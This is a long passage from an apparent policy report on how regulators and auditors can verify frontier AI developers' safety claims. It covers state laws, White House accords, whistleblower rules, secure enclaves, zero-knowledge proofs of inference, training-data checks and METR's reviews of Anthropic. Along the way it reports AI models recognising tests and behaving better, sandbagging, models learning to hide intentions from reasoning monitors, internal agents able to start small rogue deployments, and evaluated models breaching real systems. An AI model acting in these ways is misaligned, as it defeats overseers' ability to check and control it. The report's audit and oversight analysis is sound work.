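Other legislatures have not gone as far. Connecticut has its IVO pilot, and Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Virginia has asked a commission to recommend how to license auditors. The FRONTIER Act, which Weil listed among the IVO proposals, is pending in Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. Until one of these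 passes, no federal statute requires a frontier developer to submit to an audit.

### Voluntary agreements with the White House

The federal government gets its information by agreement. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, evaluate their models before release. They may supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). A tester with such a version can measure what a model can do without first getting around its refusals. None of the three state laws gives anyone access to such a version.

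An executive order in June encouraged developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to a model before its release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the period was 90 days in earlier drafts. Thirty days fits the "weeks to a few months" that Brundage and colleagues allow for their lowest level of audit.

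The government finished the detailed rules for these reviews by 1 August but didn't publish them. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. In September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked the president to release the framework. It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, but secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify because it prevents outsiders from knowing what a reviewed model was checked for.

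The six companies that signed the public White House accord of 29 September 2026 promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord set no deadlines, so the companies and the administration agreed on some in December. According to Stan, by 31 December each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls, and by 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance.

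The auditors arrive a month before the standards they would presumably audit against, and each company writes its own standards. As Desai complains, the accord also doesn't say who is qualified to assess a company, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Under its wording, a firm could help design a developer's controls and then assess them. A company could keep its promise either by hiring a team with white-box access for a year or by buying a short review of its paperwork.

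Even the Illinois law, which is not strict, bans financial interests and payment by result, and sets out what an audit report must contain. The accord's advantage is that its auditors should start more than a year before the first ones in Illinois.

### Employees who know what the auditor doesn't

The people who ran a discarded test remember it even if it was left out of the file, just as staff at PIP and Volkswagen knew what their companies were hiding. An employee can tell a regulator which question to ask, which is often the hardest thing to work out.

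The Illinois law bans contracts and policies that stop certain employees from reporting a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act, and it bans retaliation against those who do. Until 2024, for example, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements that put their vested shares at risk if they criticised the company. Large developers in Illinois must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the reports to directors every quarter, except any director accused in them.

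These protections have two gaps. First, they apply only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on a product team who notices a deleted test result may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Second, they protect reports to the state, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but the list omits the outside auditor, who is best placed to follow up a tip about missing results. Adding a few words to the Act would fix the second gap.

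Remedies differ too. California lets covered employees sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, while the New York and Illinois acts create no private right to sue, Wilson Sonsini notes. An employee in Illinois would have to use another law or depend on the attorney general to act.

The EU's whistleblower directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act, is broader. It also protects contractors, shareholders and job applicants, and in some cases people who go to the press after the authorities fail to respond. The AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025.

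Whistleblowing works best for deliberate concealment that several people know about. It won't reveal sandbagging that nobody at the company has noticed. Staff at a frontier developer may also own very valuable shares, and laws against retaliation don't remove that reason to keep quiet. A tip gives a certifier a very good lead, but the absence of tips isn't evidence that there are no problems.

### The regulator that has to know before it can ask

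Most of these powers depend on a fact that only the developer knows. The American laws apply once a model's training, including later fine-tuning, passes 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders can estimate the total but can't verify it. If a developer says that its model used slightly less, a regulator would need the computing records to prove otherwise, but it may have no right to ask for them unless the model is over the threshold.

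In Illinois, a developer's duty to publish a risk summary starts when it "deploys" a model, meaning that it makes the model available to a third party for use. A model used only by the company's own staff doesn't trigger this duty, however capable it is. The EU's AI Act likewise exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. Leading companies' most capable systems are internal, so some of the most important facts concern models that these duties don't cover.

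California and Illinois partly close the gap by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. The developer writes the summary, and if it leaves out a model, the state has no list of models to check it against. The Illinois act itself gives the state no power to inspect a model or demand the underlying test results. The attorney general could use general powers of investigation, but would first need a reason to suspect something.

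Registration helps a little because the regulator learns who the developers are. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement in Illinois, and they face a penalty of $1,000 a day for leaving false information uncorrected. The statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, but not models.

A better solution is to require developers to report large training runs before anyone knows whether the resulting model is dangerous. The EU does this in part. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold for systemic risk, which can be before training ends. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including planned ones, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

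Notice alone relies on the developer's honesty. A regulator could check it against a source the developer doesn't control, such as a cloud provider's records. That would be harder if the developer owns its data centres.

### "Trust but verify" and its critics

SB 53 rests on a theory of how to regulate under this kind of ignorance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, called it "trust but verify". The fullest defence is the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 2026).

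The argument is that AI changes so quickly that legislators who write detailed rules now may fix the wrong ones in law, but if they wait until they know more, they may act too late. So the law should first produce evidence. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, government bodies check the claims, and later laws build on what they learn. The report says the law has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

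Holding companies to safety frameworks they write themselves has several advantages. There is no agreed list of requirements for a safe frontier model, so a law that demanded compliance with one would be premature. A published framework also gives an auditor something specific to test against. And a company that breaks its own written commitment can't argue that the regulator misunderstood the technology.

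ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law relies on trust and leaves out most of the verification. It says the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's own view that the bill "does a little, not enough". Judging by the text alone, ARI is right, because SB 53 has no audit or right of inspection and lets companies decide how strict their frameworks are. It also gives companies an incentive to write vague frameworks, since it is harder to catch a company breaking a vague one.

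California can't easily tighten SB 53 either. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the final version removed the attorney general's rulemaking power and left the Department of Technology to recommend amendments to the legislature.

The Carnegie report partly acknowledges this, saying that California will need a stronger system of evaluation and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also mentions models that have exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. Under the definitions above, such incidents might not have to be reported unless people were hurt or the damage was enormous.

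Some of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with an interest in its conclusions. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, is at OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, works at the California office that receives the incident reports. The report discloses all this, and its argument doesn't depend on who makes it, but readers should know about these affiliations because the report argues for letting companies write their own safety practices.

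The dispute is partly about timing. If SB 53 is a first step, the Illinois audit looks like the second, and the approach is working roughly as its supporters hoped. ARI worried that Congress could adopt SB 53 as it stands and override the states, in which case verification might never be added.

### Powers that few have used

A statute shows what a regulator may demand, but not whether the regulator will demand it. Most of these powers are also new. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, the first Illinois audits are due in 2028, and California might not have a register of auditors until 2029.

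The effect of a law or agreement can also depend heavily on who enforces it. Under New York City's hiring law, state auditors found far more potential violations than the city had found at the same companies.

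## Ways to check a claim without exposing secrets

Developers object that giving auditors the access some of these laws provide for could lead to a model being stolen, and the risk is serious. A rival or a foreign government would pay a great deal for a frontier model's parameters, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. Auditors also often test models with the safeguards removed, so a thief who broke into an auditor's systems might get a more dangerous model than the public one.

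### When the auditor is the weak point

This has already come close to happening. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, described two security incidents in an August update. In one, that March, a researcher at METR put an AI-written app online, and a fault silently switched off the app's login check. An attacker asked the AI agent inside the app for its key to a developer's models, got it, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its ordinary work also uses large amounts of computing and produces many odd error messages.

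The key only opened public models. METR keeps sensitive material behind internal barriers, and this researcher had no access to it.

The barriers worked less well in May, when METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases. The database should have contained only results from public models, but it also held some output from sensitive ones. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. Around the same time, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models spent weeks probing METR's systems. METR investigated with its security consultants and believes the attackers never saw the sensitive material.

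The tests can also do damage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions three incidents in which Claude models, running without their cyber safeguards for an evaluation, got into real computer systems. The models had reached the internet through a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment.

The objection that checks could expose secrets has some merit, although a developer with something to hide would presumably raise it too. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show secrets to financial auditors, penetration testers and potential buyers under controlled terms.

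### Reading rooms and split teams

The simplest precaution is to let auditors read sensitive material only on the developer's premises. Two METR employees and a contractor did this at OpenAI for a total of six days in 2026, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Because the auditors take no sensitive material away, hackers can't steal it from them. But the developer controls the room, the computers and the hours, and six days isn't long to examine a frontier company.

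A developer can also show its most sensitive documents to only part of the audit team. This limits the damage one careless or dishonest auditor can do, but it makes the team more likely to miss a problem that is visible only when auditors combine what they know. The FAA had this problem with MCAS even without a confidentiality rule.

Confidentiality agreements let a developer sue an auditor who leaks, but suing does little to help once a rival has the model. The agreements can also stop an auditor from publishing a warning. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could read material too sensitive to share and give the auditor a summary. The auditor would then have to trust the system to identify what matters, and would need to know that the developer hadn't tampered with the system.

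All these arrangements require one side to trust the other with a secret. Cryptography and special hardware can reduce the trust needed, but they work only for narrow questions.

### A fingerprint on the certificate

A certificate first has to identify the exact model it covers. A product name isn't enough, because a developer can change the model without changing the name.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 64 characters. If a developer changes a single parameter out of billions, the new fingerprint looks nothing like the old one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the parameters, so the certifier can print it on a public certificate.

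An auditor can use the same method for its test questions. If it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions before the test and shows the questions to a court or regulator afterwards, anyone with the file can confirm that the auditor didn't swap in easier ones.

Matching fingerprints prove that two files are the same, but not that the model is safe. A fingerprint of the parameters alone also wouldn't change if the developer removed a filter, rewrote the model's standing instructions or connected it to new tools, so the certifier should fingerprint those as well. Even a harmless update would then break the match. That is useful if certificates are meant to lapse when something changes, but the certifier would need a quick way to approve trivial changes so that developers don't have to apply for a new certificate after each one.

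The bigger problem is that customers never have a copy of the model. They send it a question over the internet and get an answer, so a developer can quote the certified fingerprint while running a different model.

### From fingerprint to signed result

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer. The chip encrypts its memory, so even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter what goes on inside. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to use one when the developer won't reveal its model and the auditor won't reveal its questions.

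Suppose a certifier wants to know whether a model gives dangerous laboratory advice. The auditor has written 3,000 secret questions and a program that marks the answers. The procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The certifier approves the questions and the marking program. It also publishes the software that the enclave will run, so that anyone can inspect it.
2. The enclave starts up and creates two keys, a public one for locking files and a private one for unlocking them. The chip signs a statement containing the public key and a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
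3. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and compare the software's fingerprint with the published version. If both are right, the developer encrypts its model so that only this enclave can open it, and the auditor does the same with its questions and program.
4. The enclave unlocks everything, takes the fingerprints and runs the test. It keeps the model and the marking program in a separate compartment, so that neither can interfere with the record.
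5. The chip signs a statement such as "model 7c1e…, program 19aa…, questions b204…, 3,000 asked, 0 failures", and the enclave posts it in a public log.

The certifier copies the model's fingerprint and the result onto the certificate. The clean-record calculation, applied to this result, supports a claim that the model fails on at most 0.1 per cent of questions like these.

Customers can get the same protection if the developer serves the model from another enclave, which compares the model's fingerprint with the one in the log and shuts down if they differ. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model. A company would have to defeat the hardware's security to certify one model and sell another, as PIP did with its gel.

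The developer can't practise on questions it has never seen. The log also helps the certifier notice discarded tests, because it records each enclave that starts as well as each result. The certifier can then ask about any test that began but never finished.

Schnabl and colleagues built a working prototype on Amazon's cloud with the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, a very small model by current standards. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs AI models. If each of the 3,000 answers took 200 tokens, the test would cost about $35 instead of 72 cents. The delay matters far more, because the test would take almost four days instead of 50 minutes.

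That makes the enclave about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. (The paper's headline figure is 21.7 times, but its table shows that this is the cost of an ordinary processor without the enclave.) Most of the extra cost comes from not using a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves on newer GPUs could reduce the multiple to about five. In 2025, however, an enclave couldn't yet span several GPUs, as large models require.

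The prototype also had to compress the model to fit. The compressed version answered 51.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9 per cent for the original on the GPU. On a test of toxic output the two were practically the same, with about 12 and 13 bad answers out of 500. The enclave can sign a statement that one model is a compressed copy of another, but it can't show that the copy is equally safe. A certifier should therefore insist on testing the version customers will use.

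### What the enclave leaves out

Everyone has to trust the company that makes the hardware, which for this prototype was Amazon. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which signature to believe. This would make the result more believable but increase the developer's risk, because a flaw in any one maker's hardware could expose the model and the questions.

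The auditor also learns very little in this design, because it gets back one overall result and doesn't see the answers. With only a summary, an auditor would have missed two of Anthropic's three planted saboteurs. An enclave that released the conversations would solve this, but a dishonest auditor could then write a program that smuggled out pieces of the model among them. The auditor and the developer would have to agree on how much text may leave the enclave, and perhaps let somebody check it first.

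The auditor's program runs next to the model, so it could in principle use white-box tools without anyone removing the parameters. But the auditor has to write the program in advance, which makes it harder to follow up on findings, as good auditors do. Repeated rounds would help, but they would take more time and create more opportunities for a leak.

An enclave's signature on a test result is valid even if the test is bad, for example because the questions are too easy or because the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

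OpenMined, which develops privacy software, used enclaves to evaluate models as early as 2023, though Schnabl and colleagues say its approach was not general or reproducible. Developers have their own reasons to improve the technology. Anthropic has worked with the security firm Pattern Labs on servers that can read encrypted data only after passing a check that they are trustworthy, partly to protect its models from theft.

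### Proof without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof does part of the same job using only mathematics, so the person checking doesn't have to trust any chip. It lets a developer prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's parameters.

The largest demonstration is FlashProve, which Anthropic released as free software in November 2026 and described in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the parameters. After the model answers a question, a separate computer repeats the calculation and records the steps. It then encodes the record so that even one false step would change a large part of it.

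The checker looks at a small number of positions in the encoded record. The developer can't choose them because they depend on a hash of the record. In a simplified version, if a false step spoils half of the positions, the chance that 128 random checks all miss it is one in 2¹²⁸. Random numbers mixed into the record keep those positions from revealing anything about the parameters.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that preparing the model takes about 39 minutes, and that this preparation covers roughly 16 million requests. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, gives more detailed figures.

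| | Enclave prototype | FlashProve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters |
| Cost compared with ordinary use on GPUs | About 48 times the price | About 72 to 94 times the GPU time |
| Delay | The answer itself comes about 100 times more slowly | The answer comes at normal speed, and the proof takes 58 seconds, or 223 seconds for a batch of 24 |
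| Checking | Verifying a signature | 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, with a 19-megabyte file |
| Who or what to trust | The hardware maker | The mathematics and the software |

This is fast progress. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reported that the best zero-knowledge methods were thousands of times slower than ordinary use and infeasible for large models. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to make a proof for 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model and another 17.7 hours to check it, though it ran on a much smaller computer.

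FlashProve is still a prototype. It handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, about two pages of text, while frontier models can take in hundreds of thousands. It also works on a version of the model that uses only whole numbers and always picks the highest-scoring next token, and commercial models usually do neither. In one of Anthropic's examples, the ordinary version gave a boiling time of seven minutes and the whole-number version gave eight, even though nobody had tampered with anything. Until developers serve the exact version they can prove, a mismatch is only a reason to investigate further.

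The software may also have mistakes. Anthropic wrote machine-checked proofs that the protocol is sound, but Pogorelec explains that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the formally checked protocol and the running code match. Since the proof for each answer comes after the answer itself, a customer could act on a tampered reply before finding out.

### Proving that a search took place

Anthropic suggests a use for FlashProve that could help with half-hearted testing. If a developer says that a frontier model examined a piece of software and found no security flaws, FlashProve could prove that the named model spent at least a million tokens on the search and found none. Without that proof, an auditor can't tell such a search from a brief one by a cheaper model.

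With the current limit, the search would consist of about 1,000 separate snippets, and many flaws only appear when someone reads distant parts of a program together. The proof also shows only the number of tokens, not whether the prompts were any good. A developer that wanted to find nothing could use a million tokens on useless prompts, so the auditor would still have to read the prompts or write them.

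### Cheaper checks on a deployed model

Few companies will pay 70 times the normal cost to prove every reply, but a certifier can check a random sample instead. FlashProve makes its proofs after the model has replied, so the certifier can collect replies that customers have already received and choose which ones the developer must prove. If a developer used a different model for 1 per cent of its replies, 300 proofs would catch it about 95 per cent of the time. At the published speeds, one GPU could produce them in under an hour, and checking them would take about an hour and a half. A developer that had to prove one reply in every thousand would need less than 10 per cent more GPU time.

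For this to work, the developer must not know in advance which replies the certifier will pick. The developer would also need to keep records of customers' conversations, which raises privacy problems of its own.

Statistical checks need even less computation. *TOPLOC* stores a small fingerprint of a model's activations as it writes an answer. Someone with a copy of the right model can later run the text through it and check whether the activations match, allowing for small differences between chips. In the published tests, this caught every unauthorised change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. A related method called Activation-DiFR, listed by the research programme MATS, needs only two tokens of output to detect that a provider has compressed a model to save money. Its detection score was above 0.999, where 1 is perfect.

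These methods suit a certifier that already has the model, perhaps locked in an enclave. They are less secure than a cryptographic proof, because a developer that knows how the check works could try to produce activations that pass it. They are probably good enough to catch a supplier cutting costs, which is a more common temptation than elaborate fraud.

Without activations or a proof, a certifier can only compare the deployed model's answers with the certified model's. Anthropic calls judging from output alone unreliable, and a developer could make it even less reliable by sending the certifier's questions to the certified model and everyone else's to a different model.

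Checking which model is running may well be the first of these techniques to reach ordinary use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a workshop about verification, describes it as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Developers want it because it would also reveal tampering by insiders or hackers. Most remedies for information asymmetry burden the applicant and mainly benefit others, so a remedy that applicants might adopt anyway is helpful.

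### Checking what a model learned from

All these methods start with a finished model, so they can't show what data it was trained on. A certifier needs that information when a model refuses a question about a pathogen.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check a developer's claims about what data a model was trained on. The developer gives the certifier a training transcript containing the data in the order the model saw it, the training code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The certifier then tests whether that data could have produced those checkpoints.

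The most direct test is to start from one checkpoint, repeat the next stretch of training and see whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. It won't be identical, because chips introduce tiny random differences. Repeating the entire run would take as much computing as training the model, so the certifier has to pick a few stretches. If a developer had faked five stretches out of 100 and the certifier repeated ten at random, there would be only about a 42 per cent chance of including a faked one.

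Choi and colleagues therefore added a test that needs less compute and can cover every stretch of training. Language models briefly memorise the text they have just been trained on. To test for this, the certifier takes the model's average prediction error on new text and subtracts its error on a given piece of text. The difference should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on that piece and then slowly fade. If the developer claims to have used some data but there is no jump, the model probably never trained on it.

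A developer could still fake the transcript by starting it from parameters already close to the final ones or by designing data that pushes the model toward them. To prevent this, the developer has to commit in advance to a random starting point and a random order for the data.

The checks add as little as 1.3 per cent to the computation needed for training, and they caught all the published attacks that Choi and colleagues tried. But the experiments used small models, such as GPT-2 and one with a billion parameters. The method also provides good evidence but not proof, and it will almost certainly miss a change to only a few documents. That is a serious weakness for safety, because a small collection of papers on making viruses more infectious could matter more than millions of ordinary web pages.

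It doesn't solve the secrecy problem either, since the certifier has to see the data and all the checkpoints. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an earlier paper on monitoring large training runs, says developers would probably refuse to reveal this information. Running the checks inside an enclave might avoid this problem, but the enclave would have to be very large.

A perfect transcript would also describe only the model that the developer chose to submit, and the developer could be training another one elsewhere. Anthropic suggests that regulators could ask for FlashProve proofs covering a certain period, to confirm that a developer's chips were answering customers' questions and not training a new model. Those proofs would show that the chips did that work, but not that the developer had no other chips. Ruling out a secret model would require the full account of computer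 use that Brundage and colleagues expect only at their two highest levels of assurance.

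## Outside reviews of frontier AI companies since 2025

The best-documented outside reviews of frontier developers have used much simpler methods. Reviewers read the company's documents, questioned its staff and sometimes tested its models, and took many of the answers on trust. METR carried out nearly all of these reviews.

### Checking Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on "sabotage risk", the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low and asked METR to check the argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says the reviewers received the full text of the report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from Anthropic's tests, and a Slack channel for questioning staff. After about ten weeks METR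 agreed that the risk was very low, though it objected to parts of the reasoning.

Asking Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions was a particularly effective part of METR's method. The list included the assumptions that nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose and that training had not penalised it for what it wrote in its reasoning. Such penalties can teach a model to stop writing down bad intentions without giving them up. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

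Anthropic apparently hadn't known about the mistake. A disclosure form wouldn't have caught it, because the company would have given the wrong answer in good faith. Finding it took a reviewer who knew enough to ask a second question.

Other checks were much weaker. METR wanted to find out whether employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers would give the same ones. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. That employee's account was consistent with the checklist. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models. The public can read the list of assumptions but not the answers. METR said at the time that its practices wouldn't hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

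METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR read all five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report. It thought that publishing them would have harmed the company somewhat and taught the public little, but that Anthropic could have released part of one. Readers of the public version could not have checked Anthropic's reason for removing one passage, which was to protect intellectual property. METR noted that the passage was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property.

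METR again agreed with the main conclusion, that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of what the model could do unaided was a small survey of its staff, and the model might have recognised that its behaviour was being tested. In a separate summary, METR (2026) said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been public for weeks without a major incident. That is sensible evidence for a reviewer to use, but a certifier who has to decide before release wouldn't have it.

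METR also dropped or softened several objections after private correspondence with Anthropic. Anthropic said, for instance, that an automated scan for bad incentives had failed to run on 4 per cent of its training tasks, and that people had done a basic check of those tasks by hand. It also disclosed that one experiment on covert sabotage had methodological problems and probably made the model look more capable than it was. This left METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about Anthropic's other experiments. In another case, readers learn only that Anthropic explained why the model had become more willing to help with safety research, and that the explanation satisfied METR.

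### A conclusion that was right and evidence that wasn't good enough

A certifier can learn the most from the third review, in May 2026. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model to be informative, so Anthropic based the claim mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

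The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people would therefore have given the same answer whether they thought the chance was 40 per cent or zero.

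Five of the 16 employees surveyed at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on these employees, though it had read only summaries of the conversations. It also thought the survey's wording could have nudged staff towards reassuring answers, since one table had questions about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

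METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so.

A certifier in METR's position should have sent the application back. A certificate covers what the applicant has demonstrated, and Anthropic hadn't demonstrated its claim, even though the claim was probably right. The same survey could give the same reassuring result for the company's next model even if the claim were false. The evidence that did support the claim came largely from public use, so it wouldn't exist for a model used only inside the company.

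Anthropic kept a general right to veto the review's publication but didn't use it or redact anything. It also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR published two versions of its review, one on the report as submitted and one that assumed Anthropic would make the corrections it had promised. It told readers to rely on the first. Certifiers could usefully do the same, because it keeps a record of what the applicant originally filed.

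### The silent exit

Between the March and May reviews, METR was also working on a broader review covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to a wide range of private information about how it used and monitored them.

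METR assessed whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small one, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to stop. METR expected the risk to grow considerably within months. An outsider with access only to the public models could not have reached such a conclusion, because it depended on internal models and on how well each company monitored them.

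The companies couldn't veto the report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But any of them could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its private information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew because it disliked where the assessment was heading, so, as the disclosure models predict, they can't infer anything from a company's absence. METR offered this silent exit to get companies to take part. No law required them to, so the alternative may have been no report. METR could still have published the number of companies that started, much as a trial register shows how many trials began.

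The redaction terms had a similar weakness. Companies could remove or anonymise any private information about themselves, and METR noted a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR calls that a subjective judgment and says companies removed a number of interesting details without any note in the text.

METR openly says it agreed to these terms because its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the project and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although these are what a customer choosing between two developers would most want to read.

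A reader commented below the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That seems right, and the problem differs from the one in Gujarat, where auditors depended on the plants for their fees. Only a legal right to enter, not pooled fees, would help a reviewer who fears losing access.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Most pre-release reviews are fairly limited. In its September 2026 review of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information that Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. It could also query the model for ten business days. METR wrote the summary, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR approved the final text.

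By then METR had begun a much deeper assessment. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If AI helps to build better AI, models could improve faster than anyone can test them, so Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for this speed-up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

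Anthropic had published its own view in August, and METR could read the private version of that document. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two.

| Statement | Speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's public report, August | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| The private version | Just below 2, and more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
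| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version | 1.97 |
| METR's analysis of test scores, November | 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Overall judgment of most of the METR team, November | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) suggests that the August statement compared the speed of Anthropic's research with what it would be without AI's help. METR's November figures compare the models' current rate of improvement with their rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Other things also changed in that time, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

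METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the increase in the rate of progress. If the rate has doubled and the guess is right, progress without the extra help from AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI speeds it up by a factor of roughly 1.7. That factor would be 1.2 if the rate has risen to only 1.3 times the old one, and 2.1 if it has tripled. By this rough calculation, Anthropic's public statement was defensible.

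METR reasonably complained that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both the public and private versions gave the same limit, but only the private one included the company's doubts about it. Earlier examples of selective disclosure involved leaving out bad results, but here the company left out uncertainty, and it's hard to see what trade secret the caveat would have revealed. Nobody outside the company could have noticed the difference if METR hadn't read both versions.

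The estimate of 1.9 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate comes from an index that combines scores on many tests. Brinsa reports that other reasonable assumptions about how hard the tests are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

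Inside access improved METR's estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only released models could argue that one model caused a single jump, with no lasting change in pace. The scores of unreleased models make that harder to believe, and they helped raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Inside access also gave METR information that would have been misleading if taken at face value. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run.

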